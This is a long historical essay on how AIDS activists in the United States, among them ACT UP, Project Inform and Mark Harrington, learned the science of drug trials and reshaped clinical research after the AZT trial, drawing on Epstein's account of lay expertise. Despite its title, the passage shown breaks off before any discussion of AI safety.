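# How AIDS Activists Redirected Clinical Research, and What AI Safety Advocates Can Learn from Them

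## AIDS, drug testing and the first activists

AIDS activism in the United States began as self-help among people with the disease, most of them gay men, and by the late 1980s had become a campaign over medical research. Between 1987 and 1996 activists, few of whom had scientific training, pressed the government to test more drugs, test them differently and release them sooner. Many of the officials and scientists they attacked later worked with them. This section describes the disease, how American drug testing worked, and the trial that started most of the later disputes.

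### The disease

The human immunodeficiency virus (HIV) causes AIDS, the acquired immunodeficiency syndrome. It infects helper T cells, which direct the body's defence against infection and carry a protein called CD4 on their surface. The CD4 count, the number of these cells in a cubic millimetre of blood, is roughly 500 to 1,500 in a healthy adult. As the count falls, usually over years, microbes that a healthy body holds in check begin to cause illness. The deadliest of these opportunistic infections in the 1980s was pneumocystis pneumonia. Patients who recovered from one infection generally caught another.

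American doctors first reported the syndrome in June 1981. By 8 December 1986 they had reported 28,098 cases, and 15,757 of those patients had died, according to *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*, a bulletin from the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC). The real toll was higher, because reports came in late and the definition of AIDS later widened. Tallies from 1999 put deaths up to the end of 1986 at about 24,800. Reported cases reached 50,000 in December 1987, according to CDC's *The Second 100,000 Cases of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*. CDC's *Mortality Attributable to HIV Infection/AIDS* shows that a year later HIV was the third leading cause of death among men aged 25 to 44. None of these figures includes people who carried the virus and still felt well. Early in the epidemic experts guessed that 5, 10 or perhaps 20 percent of them would develop AIDS, but by the late 1980s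 they increasingly expected that nearly all would.

The federal government responded slowly to AIDS. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* (Padamsee, 2018) attributes the delay to President Ronald Reagan's cuts in federal spending and to the social conservatives among his supporters, who recoiled from a disease that the public associated with gay men. His administration delayed money that Congress had approved for AIDS programmes. This hurt medical research less than it hurt prevention, so later complaints about the government's drug researchers mostly concerned how they spent their money and how long they took.

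When scientists identified HIV in 1984, American doctors had three licensed antiviral drugs, and none of them treated it. The obvious target for a new drug was reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that HIV, as a retrovirus, uses to copy its genes from RNA into DNA before it can take over a cell. A drug that blocks the enzyme should protect uninfected cells, though it cannot clear the virus from infected ones. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute (NCI) soon found that suramin, an old drug for parasites, blocked the enzyme and protected cells in the test tube. In patients it reduced the virus without improving their health, and in a larger study it appeared to cause adrenal failure in several people and may have hastened some deaths.

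### How a drug reached the market

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). From 1938, the law required the company to show that the drug was safe. In 1962, Congress added a requirement to prove that the drug worked, prompted by the birth defects that thalidomide had caused. The FDA had never approved thalidomide, but some pregnant Americans had taken it in studies. Proof of efficacy was an odd remedy for a safety problem, but this second requirement made drug approval a long process.

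The FDA usually asked for the proof in three stages. In Phase I, investigators give the drug to a few people to learn how toxic it is and what dose to use. In Phase II, they give it to more people, for longer, to test whether it works. Phase III trials are larger still and often compare the drug with existing treatments. The three phases and the FDA review that followed typically took six to eight years.

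Phases II and III normally use randomised controlled trials. Patients who take a new drug may improve for reasons unrelated to it, such as eating better, feeling hopeful or a temporary easing of the illness. Investigators therefore assign patients at random to groups, called arms. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure, so a large difference at the end probably comes from the drug. One arm, the control, gets the existing treatment or, if there is none, a placebo, which is an identical-looking dummy pill. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors treating them know who has which pill, so their hopes cannot bias what they report. A statistician then works out how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers take a result seriously if this would happen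 less than one time in twenty.

Doctors had good reason to distrust their own impressions. Douglas Richman, a virologist at the University of California at San Diego, liked to cite three treatments for viral diseases that physicians had believed in. When other researchers tested these treatments in placebo-controlled trials, each did more harm than the placebo.

The answer to a trial can become clear before its planned end. To catch this, a panel called a data and safety monitoring board looks at the results at intervals while the investigators remain blind. Each look increases the risk of a false difference arising by chance, so the board needs a wider gap to stop a trial early than the one-in-twenty test requires.

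The board also checks that the trial still meets an ethical condition. Investigators may assign treatments at random only while there is real uncertainty, which ethicists call equipoise, about which arm is better. Once that uncertainty is gone, an investigator who keeps randomizing patients is knowingly giving some of them the worse treatment.

### The AZT trial

Azidothymidine, or AZT, was the first drug against HIV to get through this system. Jerome Horwitz of the Michigan Cancer Foundation had made it in the early 1960s, with NCI money, hoping to stop cancer cells from dividing. It did nothing for mice with leukaemia. In late 1984 Samuel Broder of the NCI asked drug companies to send him anything they had that might block a retrovirus. Burroughs Wellcome, the American subsidiary of a British firm, sent ten compounds, and in February 1985 Broder's colleague Hiroaki Mitsuya found that AZT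 was strongly active against the virus. The drug resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. Reverse transcriptase adds it to the growing DNA chain, but nothing can attach after it, so the copying stops. Healthy cells have to make DNA too, so the researchers had reason to expect side effects.

The phase I trial of AZT began in July 1985 with nineteen patients. Over six weeks the drug appeared to hold back the virus in fifteen of them, and some felt better. Mitsuya and his colleagues would not conclude that it worked, because the trial had no control arm and just being in a study can improve patients' appetite, which in turn can strengthen their immune system.

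The phase II trial of AZT started in February 1986 at a dozen medical centres and was to run until December. *Time*'s *A Ray of Hope in the Fight Against Aids*, published that autumn, reported that Burroughs Wellcome and an independent board had agreed in advance to stop the trial if AZT proved toxic, and to offer it at once to the placebo arm if it proved clearly beneficial. The company's project director expected neither outcome. The 282 patients either had AIDS and had recently recovered from a first bout of pneumocystis pneumonia, or had advanced "AIDS-related complex", a name for serious symptoms that fell short of the definition of AIDS. They were randomly assigned, 145 to AZT and 137 to placebo, to take one capsule every four hours for 24 weeks.

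The trial ended in September 1986 after the board reviewed the data. *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) reported the benefits, and a companion paper, *The toxicity of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987), reported the harms.

| Outcome | AZT (145 patients) | Placebo (137 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 19 |
| Patients with opportunistic infections | 24 | 45 |
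| Severe anaemia | 24% | 4% |
| Repeated blood transfusions | 21% | 4% |
| Severe shortage of neutrophils, a white blood cell | 16% | 2% |

If AZT had no effect, a gap in deaths this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Nobody seriously doubted that AZT had kept people alive over those months, but its effect over years was unclear. Only 27 of the 282 patients had completed the full 24 weeks, and among those with AIDS the rise in CD4 count had disappeared after 12 weeks. When researchers followed 229 of the patients further, 57.6 percent of the original AZT arm was alive 21 months after starting treatment, according to NIAID's *Understanding AZT and AIDS*. That was better than without the drug, but about two in five had died.

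Stopping the trial also prevented a clean long-term comparison, because the placebo patients now took AZT too. Some officials and researchers had been so worried about the effect on future research that they asked reporters to hold the story until the government had decided what to do. Burroughs Wellcome first offered the drug free to people who had had pneumocystis pneumonia within the past 120 days. After doctors and patients protested that the limit was arbitrary, the company extended the offer to everyone who had ever had it, roughly 7,000 people.

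On 20 March 1987 the FDA approved AZT, two years after Mitsuya's test-tube result and without a Phase III study. The agency's advisory committee had recommended approval, with only its chairman, Itzhak Brook, voting against. Brook was uneasy about the missing long-term data. He and several other members also worried that, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug to anyone, people with HIV and few or no symptoms would soon be taking a toxic drug with no evidence that it would help them, which is what happened. Burroughs Wellcome set the price at 8,000 to 10,000 dollars a year.

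### What the result did to other trials

After September 1986, investigators could no longer honestly say that the value of AZT was unknown, so they could not ethically give a placebo to patients with advanced AIDS. Anthony Fauci directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that ran most federal trials of AIDS drugs, and he found that this change had undone much of his institute's work. He explained that every plan it had for testing a new antiviral in these patients included a placebo arm and now had to be rewritten to use AZT instead.

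Two active drugs usually differ less from each other than an active drug differs from a placebo, so a trial that compares them tends to need more patients or more time. Trials that used AZT also needed a supply of it from Burroughs Wellcome, which owned the drug. The company quickly provided AZT for a trial in combination with acyclovir, another of its own products, but NIAID waited six months for permission to use it in a trial with alpha interferon, which a competitor made.

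NIAID went on comparing AZT with a placebo in people who had HIV but no symptoms. Fischl's patients had been very ill, so their results did not show whether the drug helped people without symptoms.

### Patients and subjects

Equipoise describes the researcher's state of mind, and a patient may not share it. Someone who expects to die within a year or two can reasonably prefer an unproven drug to a sugar pill, even if experts are undecided. The rules of medical research were a response to scandals in which doctors had used people without their knowledge. In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher published a list of such cases, and a few years later the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had for decades left hundreds of poor black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treatment for syphilis to study the disease. Congress and the NIH responded with ethics guidelines and review boards.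 These protected people from being experimented on, but many sick people now wanted to join studies. In December 1985, when the NCI announced a small study of a new cancer treatment, two thousand people telephoned within two days to ask how to join.

Investigators saw a trial as an experiment that would help later patients, but for a person with AIDS in 1986 it was often the only lawful way to get a drug. This led to conflict over particular rules. Fischl and her colleagues barred participants in their AZT trial from taking other medicines because these might have made the comparison with the placebo less clear, and people at risk of fatal infections saw this as a refusal of care. The trial also could not show that AZT prolonged life unless enough people on the placebo died.

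Some participants in Miami opened their capsules and tasted them to find out whether they were getting the drug, since AZT was bitter and the placebo sweet. Burroughs Wellcome then made the placebo bitter too. Patients in Miami and San Francisco reportedly took their pills to chemists for analysis, and others pooled their supplies so that everyone would get some of the drug. The investigators replied that blood tests had found AZT in few placebo patients. Sharing could improve a placebo patient's odds, but if many had done it, the difference between the arms would have shrunk and everyone else would have waited longer for the trial's answer.

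Cancer doctors had faced this problem before. They routinely enrolled their own patients in trials, so they were used to being both physician and researcher. Infectious disease specialists, however, had mostly studied illnesses that their subjects would survive.

Mathilde Krim, a New York cancer researcher who co-chaired the American Foundation for AIDS Research, called the AZT trial "an insult to morality". She proposed comparing people on the drug with the medical records of similar patients from earlier years. Richman replied that AZT would probably have failed such a test. It made no difference to the rate of opportunistic infections for the first six weeks, and it took even longer to affect survival. Its toxicity showed early, so doctors without a placebo arm might have dropped it. He had a point about those first weeks, but by September nineteen people on placebo had died and one on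 AZT, a gap so wide that a comparison with old records might well have shown it too. However, nobody could have known beforehand that the gap would be so wide, and records from a time when care was different are a poor guide to a drug with a modest effect.

### NIAID's slow start

In 1986 the NIH announced a national network of fourteen centres for testing AIDS drugs, with $100 million in federal money. Fauci promised to have 1,000 patients in trials by the start of 1987, but in April of that year there were 350.

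Activists blamed the delay on incompetence. NIAID had taken charge because HIV is infectious, but unlike the NCI, it had never run trials on this scale. Some researchers answered that good trials take time to design. Fauci attributed the delay to AZT and to Burroughs Wellcome. The AZT result did upset the plans for new antivirals, which explains part of the delay, but it came only three or four months before his own deadline. His explanation accounts for less of the delay in the trials of pentamidine, a drug that doctors hoped would prevent pneumocystis pneumonia. NIAID's researchers rated it a high priority in February 1987 but did not enroll their first patients until June 1988, after more than a year of rewriting the plans and negotiating with the manufacturer.

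Fauci seems to have accepted some of the criticism. In 1987 he replaced the network with the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG) and hired Daniel Hoth from the NCI to run it. Hoth later attributed the trouble to professional habit. Cancer specialists knew that important questions need large joint trials, but infectious-disease researchers, who advanced by publishing their own studies, preferred to run their own trials.

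### The first activists

In early 1985 some people with AIDS learned that ribavirin, which seemed to block the virus in the test tube, was on sale in Mexican border towns for two dollars a box, and couriers began carrying it past US customs. One of the smugglers was Martin Delaney, a business consultant near San Francisco. Years earlier he had joined a trial of a hepatitis drug that cured him but permanently damaged the nerves in his feet. He thought the cure was worth the damage, but the investigators thought the drug too toxic and ended the trial, and nobody else could get it. In October 1985 Delaney founded Project Inform, at first to monitor people who were already taking unapproved drugs. It went on to advise patients on treatment and to lobby the FDA.

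John James, a former computer programmer in San Francisco, started the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News* in 1986 and had 3,500 subscribers within a year. In its third issue, that May, he told readers that an effective, inexpensive and probably safe treatment, AZT, already existed but that doctors might not have it for two years. He calculated that if deaths doubled every year, a two-year delay would account for three quarters of all the deaths that had ever occurred, since half would fall in the last year and a quarter in the year before. Deaths rose more slowly, by about a third a year in 1987 and 1988, but those two years still accounted for some 60 percent of all AIDS deaths up to that point. Four months before the monitoring board, James recognized that AZT had some effect, but he was wrong about its price and too hopeful about its safety, and his calculation assumed a drug that would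 keep saving people, which AZT did not do. His more lasting argument was that readers should stop relying on experts to interpret the research for them, and that people without scientific training could learn to follow it.

In March 1987 the playwright Larry Kramer asked an audience at a gay and lesbian community centre in New York whether they wanted a new organisation devoted to political action. Two days later about 300 people met to form ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power. On 24 March, four days after the FDA approved AZT, 250 of them demonstrated on Wall Street for faster access to experimental drugs, and police arrested seventeen. Independent chapters followed in other cities, including one in San Francisco that grew out of protests against the price of AZT. By the end of 1988, more than 150 people were attending the New York chapter's weekly meetings. Members were mostly white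 men. In a survey of 413 members, 35 percent had done some postgraduate study and more than half had been on demonstrations before. Their demand was "drugs into bodies", and their first major target was the FDA, where they protested at the headquarters in October 1988.

### Undone science

Sociologists later called the kind of research these groups found missing "undone science". Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues (2002), in *Science Studies and Activism*, used the term for socially relevant research that gets little attention, often because no group has both the money and an interest in it. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, defined it as research that social movements or civil-society organisations identify as worth doing but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. They argue that because research is expensive and elites set funders' priorities, the choice of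 questions tends to favour elite interests, though movements can sometimes get round this. Hess, in *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, notes that movements also try to do the missing research themselves.

*From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* gives the obvious medical example of undone research: rare diseases, which researchers neglected until patient associations drew attention to them. In 1987, AIDS was no longer neglected in this way. The NIH had a budget for drug trials, and companies could see from AZT that there was money to be made. AIDS treatment research was undone only in the narrower sense that it was incomplete. The gaps tended to be in work that a particular institution had little reason to hurry, such as testing one company's drug in combination with a rival's.

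Whether a gap counts as undone science also depends on who is judging. Frickel and his co-authors borrow a distinction between knowledge that people lack and want, and "negative knowledge", which people consider dangerous or not worth having. Activists in New York and San Francisco wanted trials of every compound that had acted against HIV in a test tube; Fauci replied that most of them were of dubious value. Woodhouse and colleagues concede that such disputes have no conclusive answer, because nobody has a formula for the right balance of research. Sometimes, though, we can check how individual drugs turned out. The day before the Wall Street demonstration, Kramer published an article in the *New York Times* demanding to know why the FDA was withholding eight named drugs. Only one of them, a relative of AZT called ddC, later won approval as a treatment for HIV.

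## Learning the science and being heard by researchers

Kramer's list of drugs exposed a weakness in the activists' position in 1987. They could demand more drugs, but few of them could tell a promising compound from a hopeless one, and researchers had no reason to ask their opinion. This weakness mattered more as their attention moved from the FDA to NIAID. Faster approval would do little good if there were few drugs to approve, so by the end of 1988 the more technically minded activists were arguing about who could join NIAID's trials, what the trials compared, and how investigators decided that a drug had worked. To win those arguments, they had to learn some medicine and statistics.

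### How they learned

Gay men with AIDS were better placed than most patients to learn the science and be heard by researchers. In *Impure Science*, the sociologist Steven Epstein (1996) contrasts them with people who have heart disease, who would first have to find one another. Gay men in New York and San Francisco already had organisations and newspapers. They also had some experience of arguing with doctors, since one aim of the gay movement had been to stop medicine from treating homosexuality as an illness. Many of the women who joined them had learned to question medical advice in the feminist health movement. People who tested positive for HIV also usually had some years of outwardly normal health, which gave them time to study. By 1988, a trained opera singer who directed a New York buyers club, a group that imported unapproved drugs and sold them cheaply to patients, was taking about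 ten calls a day from physicians who wanted his advice.

Iris Long was the activists' first teacher in New York. She was a 53-year-old chemist who had stopped working and was caring for her mother in Queens. She did not have HIV and had no ties to the gay community. She had spent about twenty years in pharmaceutical chemistry, partly on nucleosides, the family of compounds that includes AZT. When she came to ACT UP in 1987, she brought information about a NIAID trial and explained what kinds of drug it used. According to United in Anger, the study guide to a documentary about the movement, Long and David Kirschenbaum founded ACT UP New York's Treatment and Data Committee, whose members read the medical literature and reported back to the full meeting. POZ's *Iris Long*, a profile in a magazine for people with HIV, credits her with introducing treatment activism to the grassroots movement.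 That is fair for New York, but Delaney and James had started earlier in San Francisco. Gay City News reported that when Long died in April 2026, Fauci called her the activists' "scientific North Star".

Some other members had medical training, such as Andy Zysman of the San Francisco chapter, who was an emergency physician. But most of the leading treatment activists started as novices. Jim Eigo, a committee member with a background in the arts, called them displaced intellectuals from other fields. Mark Harrington had studied German culture at Harvard, waited tables in a coffeehouse and written scripts for a film company. His only preparation was his father's subscription to *Scientific American*, which he thought had at least kept him from being afraid of science. After joining ACT UP, he stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand about the science and the federal bureaucracy.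 The list grew into a fifty-page glossary, which ACT UP gave to its members.

Activists usually studied in the reverse order of a medical school, which G'dali Braverman, a San Francisco activist, called "ass-backwards". An activist would begin with the protocol of one trial, the document that sets out who may join and what will happen to them, because patients had been asked to enroll. The protocol named a drug, so the activist next learned how the drug worked, which led back to how HIV copies itself and damages the immune system. Other parts of the protocol led to institutions such as the FDA, the drug companies and the committees that advised the government. A reader of the 1986 AZT protocol, for instance, would have had to learn what reverse transcriptase was, why the investigators barred other medicines, and what a monitoring board was for. This approach left gaps in subjects that no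 current trial touched, but everything an activist learned bore on a decision that some patient was facing.

Brenda Lein understood almost nothing at her first meeting of the San Francisco chapter's Treatment Issues Committee. Another member handed her about a foot of papers on a protein that stimulates the bone marrow to make white blood cells. She read them about ten times and concluded that medicine was like surfing, in that an outsider mostly had to pick up the lingo.

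Project Inform tried to spread the skill more widely. In October 1987 it told readers of its newsletter to distrust personal testimonials and gave them questions to ask about any reported treatment: who had done the research, which journal had published it, how many people had taken part, what the controls were, whether there was a plausible account of how the drug acted on the virus, and how the researchers had measured the effect. Epstein finds the advice surprisingly conventional, since a medical student would learn much the same list. It includes no warning, for example, that a good idea might come from someone the leading journals ignored.

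### Epstein's account of credibility

Learning a subject doesn't guarantee that researchers in the field will listen. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, treats being heard as a separate problem of credibility, which he defines as the capacity to win supporters for a claim, to get others to accept it as authoritative knowledge, and to present oneself as the sort of person who can speak for science. Degrees, publications and university posts normally supply credibility, and few of the activists had any of them. But the experts had lost some of their own credibility because the public expected doctors to deal with an epidemic, and they failed to do so quickly. This gave outsiders an opening, and Epstein describes four tactics that activists used to take advantage of it.

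Activists found that once they could talk comfortably about virology, researchers felt bound by professional norms to answer their arguments. Lein, an activist who wore a mohawk, seven earrings in one ear and a ratty jacket, could see scientists dismiss her as she came in. Once she showed that she knew the material, they often took her concerns seriously, if reluctantly.

The best example is a hearing in early 1989. The government had set up a committee under Louis Lasagna, an authority on clinical trials at Tufts University, to review its procedures for cancer and AIDS drugs. One witness, a well-dressed woman who was dying of breast cancer, spoke in moderate tones about the need for new therapies. About fifty casually dressed AIDS activists also came, and dangled their watches to show that time was running out. Lasagna remembered the display, but he was more impressed that the New York group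 seemed to have read everything he had ever written. He added that they quoted whatever served their purpose. Using his work this way took an advocate's skill as much as a scientist's, but the activists had to understand the work first.

**Speaking for trial subjects.** Investigators need patients who will enroll in a trial and follow its rules, and activists presented themselves as the people who knew what those patients would accept. They also explained trials to patients. Rebecca Smith of ACT UP New York helped produce a booklet, *Deciding to Enter an AIDS/HIV Drug Trial*, with an outline of the approval process, a glossary and a checklist of questions to ask before signing up. Fauci later said one reason for bringing activists in was that NIAID needed a feel for "what would play in Peoria". Activists could also bring hundreds of angry people to a researcher's door, and Epstein thinks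 this mattered as much as their claim to speak for patients.

The members of ACT UP New York only partly resembled the patients they spoke for. In a survey of 413 members by the sociologist Gilbert Elbaz, 80 percent were men, 78 percent were white, and most did not have HIV. Men also made up about nine in ten of the Americans diagnosed with AIDS in the 1980s, but roughly four in ten of those diagnosed were black or Hispanic, so race was a larger mismatch. Members without HIV would also never be subjects in an AIDS drug trial. The negotiators were a still narrower group, mostly white, middle-class and well educated, like most of the scientists they negotiated with. Their background probably helped them get a hearing, but it also set them apart from many of the patients they spoke for.

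Some activists knew they did not speak for everyone with AIDS. Michelle Roland of the San Francisco chapter, who was by then finishing medical school, said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Donald Abrams, a gay doctor who ran AIDS trials in the same city, asked what right activists had to speak for the gay community when he belonged to it too.

The mismatch mattered more for some questions than for others. A man who had nursed several friends could say with some confidence that patients would not give up a medicine that prevented pneumonia in order to join a study. He was less able to speak for drug users, or for black patients who remembered Tuskegee and might prefer to stay out of experiments altogether. NIH later required the activists elected to the ACTG's committees to come from all the affected communities, though gay men continued to play the leading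 part.

Activists also differed in how well they understood the science. Elbaz distinguished the "lay expert" activists from the "lay lay" activists, who came to meetings and demonstrations but could not follow the technical discussion. The "lay lay" activists had to trust Harrington's account of a trial much as patients had once had to trust Fauci's.

**Combining moral and scientific arguments.** Early AIDS trials enrolled mostly middle-class white men. Activists demanded places for women, people of colour, people who injected drugs and people with haemophilia, on grounds of both fairness and science. They believed dying patients had a right to accept the risk of an experiment, so they saw a place in a trial as a benefit that was unjust to withhold. They also made a scientific argument that some biostatisticians already supported. Doctors would prescribe an approved drug to all kinds of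 patients, and investigators who had tested it on only one kind could not be sure how safe or effective it was for the rest.

Together these arguments put researchers who preferred uniform groups on the defensive. They could answer the point about fairness by saying that a trial is an experiment, not a form of treatment, but they then had to explain why they wanted an experiment whose result might not apply to half the people who would take the drug.

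The method works only when ethical and statistical arguments support the same demand, which they did not in the case of placebos. In 1988 ACT UP New York held that giving a placebo to any group of seriously ill subjects was unethical. The claim was morally powerful and helped to recruit members, but when no treatment has been shown to work, a placebo arm is often the quickest way to find out whether a new one does. By 1994 nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos in that situation, and many described their earlier position as naive.

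**Activists took a side in disputes the experts already had.** In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, described two schools of thought about clinical trials. "Fastidious" researchers wanted uniform patients and as few complications as possible, to get clean results. "Pragmatic" researchers wanted trials to resemble ordinary practice, with its mixed patients and ambiguous cases, because doctors would have to apply the results there. The ethicist Robert Levine took up the distinction in a 1986 book, and in September 1988 John James explained it to the readers of *AIDS Treatment News*.

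Feinstein named a problem that patients had already run into. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was losing his sight to cytomegalovirus, a common infection in people with AIDS. He wanted to join the trial of a drug that might save his sight, but the investigators excluded anyone who had already taken another drug for the condition, as he had. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for the next trial. In 1989, shortly before his death, Sutton complained that investigators who demanded clean data were punishing people for treating their illness early. Thanks to Feinstein, activists could present this complaint as one side of a respectable dispute within medicine, and they could find allies with credentials.

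Epstein concedes that the activists' success owed a good deal to existing divisions among the experts. Many of the changes the activists wanted were already standard in cancer trials, and the biostatisticians who had moved from cancer to AIDS knew it. Opponents of nuclear power had also benefited from divisions among experts. Taking advantage of such divisions offers little help when the experts agree and are wrong.

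### The FDA demonstration of October 1988

ACT UP combined protest with technical argument in its largest action of the period, the 1988 demonstration at FDA headquarters. That September, members of the New York chapter, among them Eigo, Harrington and Long, wrote an *FDA Action Handbook* to prepare demonstrators. Epstein puts its length at 35 pages, while *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action*, an account by the Washington public broadcaster WETA, puts it at more than forty. The handbook covered the agency's history, the standard approval process and the exclusion of various groups from trials. It included a section of "drug horror stories" and charged that other agencies were negligent but only the FDA was actively blocking promising drugs. With this preparation, ordinary marchers could explain to reporters what they wanted and why.

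The chapter's media committee boiled the handbook down to a few demands:

- People with AIDS should have immediate access to any drug that had proved safe in a Phase I trial and was theoretically effective.
- Researchers should stop using double-blind trials with placebos and adopt other designs.
- The FDA should not tolerate trials that barred participants from taking medicines to prevent opportunistic infections.
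- Trials should be open to people from every affected population.
- Medicaid, the public insurance programme for the poor, and private insurers should pay for experimental treatments.

The first of these was a lot to ask. A Phase I trial as short and small as AZT's is weak evidence of safety. "Theoretically effective" would have covered soluble CD4, a genetically engineered decoy meant to draw HIV away from T cells. It was one of the most admired ideas of the time, but it did nothing to control the infection when investigators gave it to patients.

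On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand people surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Some lay on the ground under cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo". Peter Staley, a 27-year-old former bond trader with HIV, climbed the front of the building and taped up a banner reading "Silence = Death". Organisers had sent out a press kit and arranged interviews, and they lined up protesters with placards naming their home states so that each reporter could find a local story. The police, some in rubber gloves for fear of infection, arrested nearly 175 people according to WETA and two hundred according to Epstein. Most faced only loitering charges.

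Two weeks later a small group sat down with FDA officials. David Barr, a lawyer in the New York chapter, recalled that they had chosen in advance about five of their forty or so demands, ones these officials could deal with, and ranked them. Barr thought the meeting went differently from earlier ones because the activists had shown their "firepower" in the street and then turned up knowing the issues. Both seem necessary, because a crowd cannot argue about the wording of a trial's entry criteria, and officials can easily put off a well-informed letter from eight people.

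Combining protest with negotiation was awkward, since activists had to work with officials they had just called murderers, and some members opposed negotiating at all. Harrington saw no contradiction, and cited Margaret Thatcher's remark that she could do business with Gorbachev. Animal rights campaigners, by contrast, mostly treated researchers as enemies and refused to deal with them.

It is harder to say what the demonstration achieved. Within the week the FDA issued a rule promising faster approval of drugs for AIDS and other life-threatening illnesses, and Delaney said activists had got "a nickel when we needed a dollar". The rule came out before the negotiators met the officials, so they cannot take credit for it. The demonstration may have affected its timing, but agencies do not usually write a regulation in a few days, so the FDA had very likely started on it earlier.

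Staley overstated the FDA's concessions when he said in 2023 that it had given in to almost all of the demands within nine months. ACTG 019, NIAID's trial of AZT in people without symptoms, still had a placebo arm in July 1989. The trial stopped that August because its monitoring board had seen enough data, not because activists objected to placebos.

Harrington remembered feeling euphoric after the Lasagna hearing a few months later, but also some regret, because being heard meant that the activists would now share responsibility for what happened and could never again be so sure that they were right. Disagreement over how close to get to the government contributed to a split in the New York chapter in 1992.

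### Competence or politics

Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, think that Epstein gives too much weight to politics. They base their argument on a distinction between two kinds of expertise. Someone with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, such as running an assay or treating a patient. Someone with interactional expertise cannot do the work but has spent so long among people who do that he speaks their language fluently and can make sound judgements about it. Examples include technical managers and sports coaches who could not play at their team's level. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo accept that protest may have got scientists' attention, but they doubt that the activists would have changed established practice without also learning enough to propose workable alternatives to the trials they attacked. They describe the outcome as a full merger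 of two cultures, which they think few outsiders can achieve. Their general advice is for scientists themselves to learn what experienced outsiders know.

Collins's and Epstein's accounts are closer than this suggests. Epstein calls learning the language and culture of medicine the activists' most crucial route to credibility, and he denies that political pressure alone was enough. They disagree about what the learning did. Collins holds that it gave activists a true understanding of trials, and that their proposals prevailed because they were good. Epstein holds that it was one of several ways activists got researchers to believe them. He adds that activists also changed what researchers would count as a qualification, so that knowing which trials patients would put up with became a form of expertise.

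Collins and his colleagues test for interactional expertise with what they call the imitation game. A judge who knows the field questions an outsider and a specialist without seeing them, and tries to tell which is which. If Harrington had taken this test in 1988 and again in 1994, we would know how much he had learned, but not whether that was why researchers changed their trials.

The order of events is more informative about whether competence made researchers listen. Competence would look like the cause if researchers had given way only to activists who had already mastered the subject, but Harrington was addressing the government's leading AIDS researchers before he had. The virologist Douglas Richman remembered that at Harrington's first meeting with the ACTG, he lectured the members on cytomegalovirus so inaccurately that Richman would have punished a medical student for it. In Richman's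 view, Harrington later became a very sophisticated contributor, but something other than competence had got him into the room.

Cases where either technical knowledge or public pressure was missing are also useful. Biostatisticians had the knowledge but not the public pressure, and according to Rebecca Smith they had been making some of the activists' criticisms for years before the activists arrived. Without pressure, those criticisms had evidently been slow to take effect. As an example of pressure without knowledge, Collins and colleagues point to the parents who came to believe, on the word of the doctor Andrew Wakefield, that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism. These parents won wide sympathy in the press and frightened others out of vaccinating, and measles returned in many places. In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki refused to distribute antiretroviral drugs during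 an AIDS epidemic, and many babies caught HIV who might have escaped it. Collins and colleagues concede that Mbeki's case supports Epstein in a way, since Mbeki had power and got what he wanted. But neither he nor the parents persuaded the researchers.

Epstein's paper gives a smaller example of the same point. In 1992 the organisers of a conference on Lyme disease reinstated several talks they had rejected, because patients' support groups demanded it. One member of the programme committee told a reporter that he had not even been consulted, and that nonscience had no place at a scientific meeting. The patients got their speakers onto the platform but gained no credibility with him.

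The best evidence would come from the ACTG's own records. A historian could list every change that activists proposed to a trial, ask statisticians today how sound each one was, estimate how much pressure was behind it, and see which ones the investigators adopted. Collins would be largely right if investigators adopted sound proposals regardless of pressure, but politics would explain more if they adopted whichever proposals had the most pressure behind them. Activists pressed the placebo demand as hard as any other, but the statistical case against it was good, and it failed. This suggests that pressure got activists a hearing and that the quality of the argument then strongly influenced which demands lasted, though one demand isn't enough to establish this.

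The scientists' testimony is weaker evidence than it looks. Fauci said that some activists had no idea what they were talking about, but that others were brilliant, more so than some scientists. He and Richman both spoke to Epstein in 1994, after years of working with the activists they described. An official who had given way under pressure would have good reason to remember being persuaded instead.

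## Running drug trials in doctors' offices

While Harrington and others were learning to argue with researchers, another part of the movement had begun running its own trials. Most people with AIDS went to private doctors or public clinics, and many of those doctors were already prescribing drugs that nobody had properly tested against the disease. The doctors could turn this into a trial by assigning the treatments at random and recording the results.

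### Two research groups

San Francisco's County Community Consortium began in March 1985 as a way for researchers at San Francisco General Hospital to tell local doctors about their studies. The consortium's chairman, Donald Abrams, describes what happened next in the National Commission on AIDS's *Transcript of Proceedings* (1990). The doctors wanted to do research, not just refer patients to it. They met monthly for half a year to plan a comparison of four ways to prevent a second bout of pneumocystis pneumonia, all already in use in the city. The trial opened in July 1986 but soon collapsed because AZT had become available to the same patients, with limits on what else they could take, and they preferred to wait for it.

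In New York, people with AIDS started their own research group, the Community Research Initiative (CRI), in May 1987. It opened under the city's People with AIDS Coalition, with help from several doctors, including Joseph Sonnabend. According to Epstein, people with HIV helped decide which trials the CRI ran. They also set its policy on placebos and insisted that women and minorities could join. John James argued in *AIDS Treatment News* that giving patients this role was good for the science too, because patients who had agreed to a trial's rules would have less reason to take other drugs in secret. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing cheating rates in similar trials with and without patients in charge.

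The two models later moved closer together. By 1990 the Consortium had a monthly forum of people with AIDS and their advocates, who suggested trials and reviewed every plan, though its doctors still came up with most of the studies. By then the CRI was taking contracts from drug companies that were also impatient with NIAID.

### The pentamidine trial

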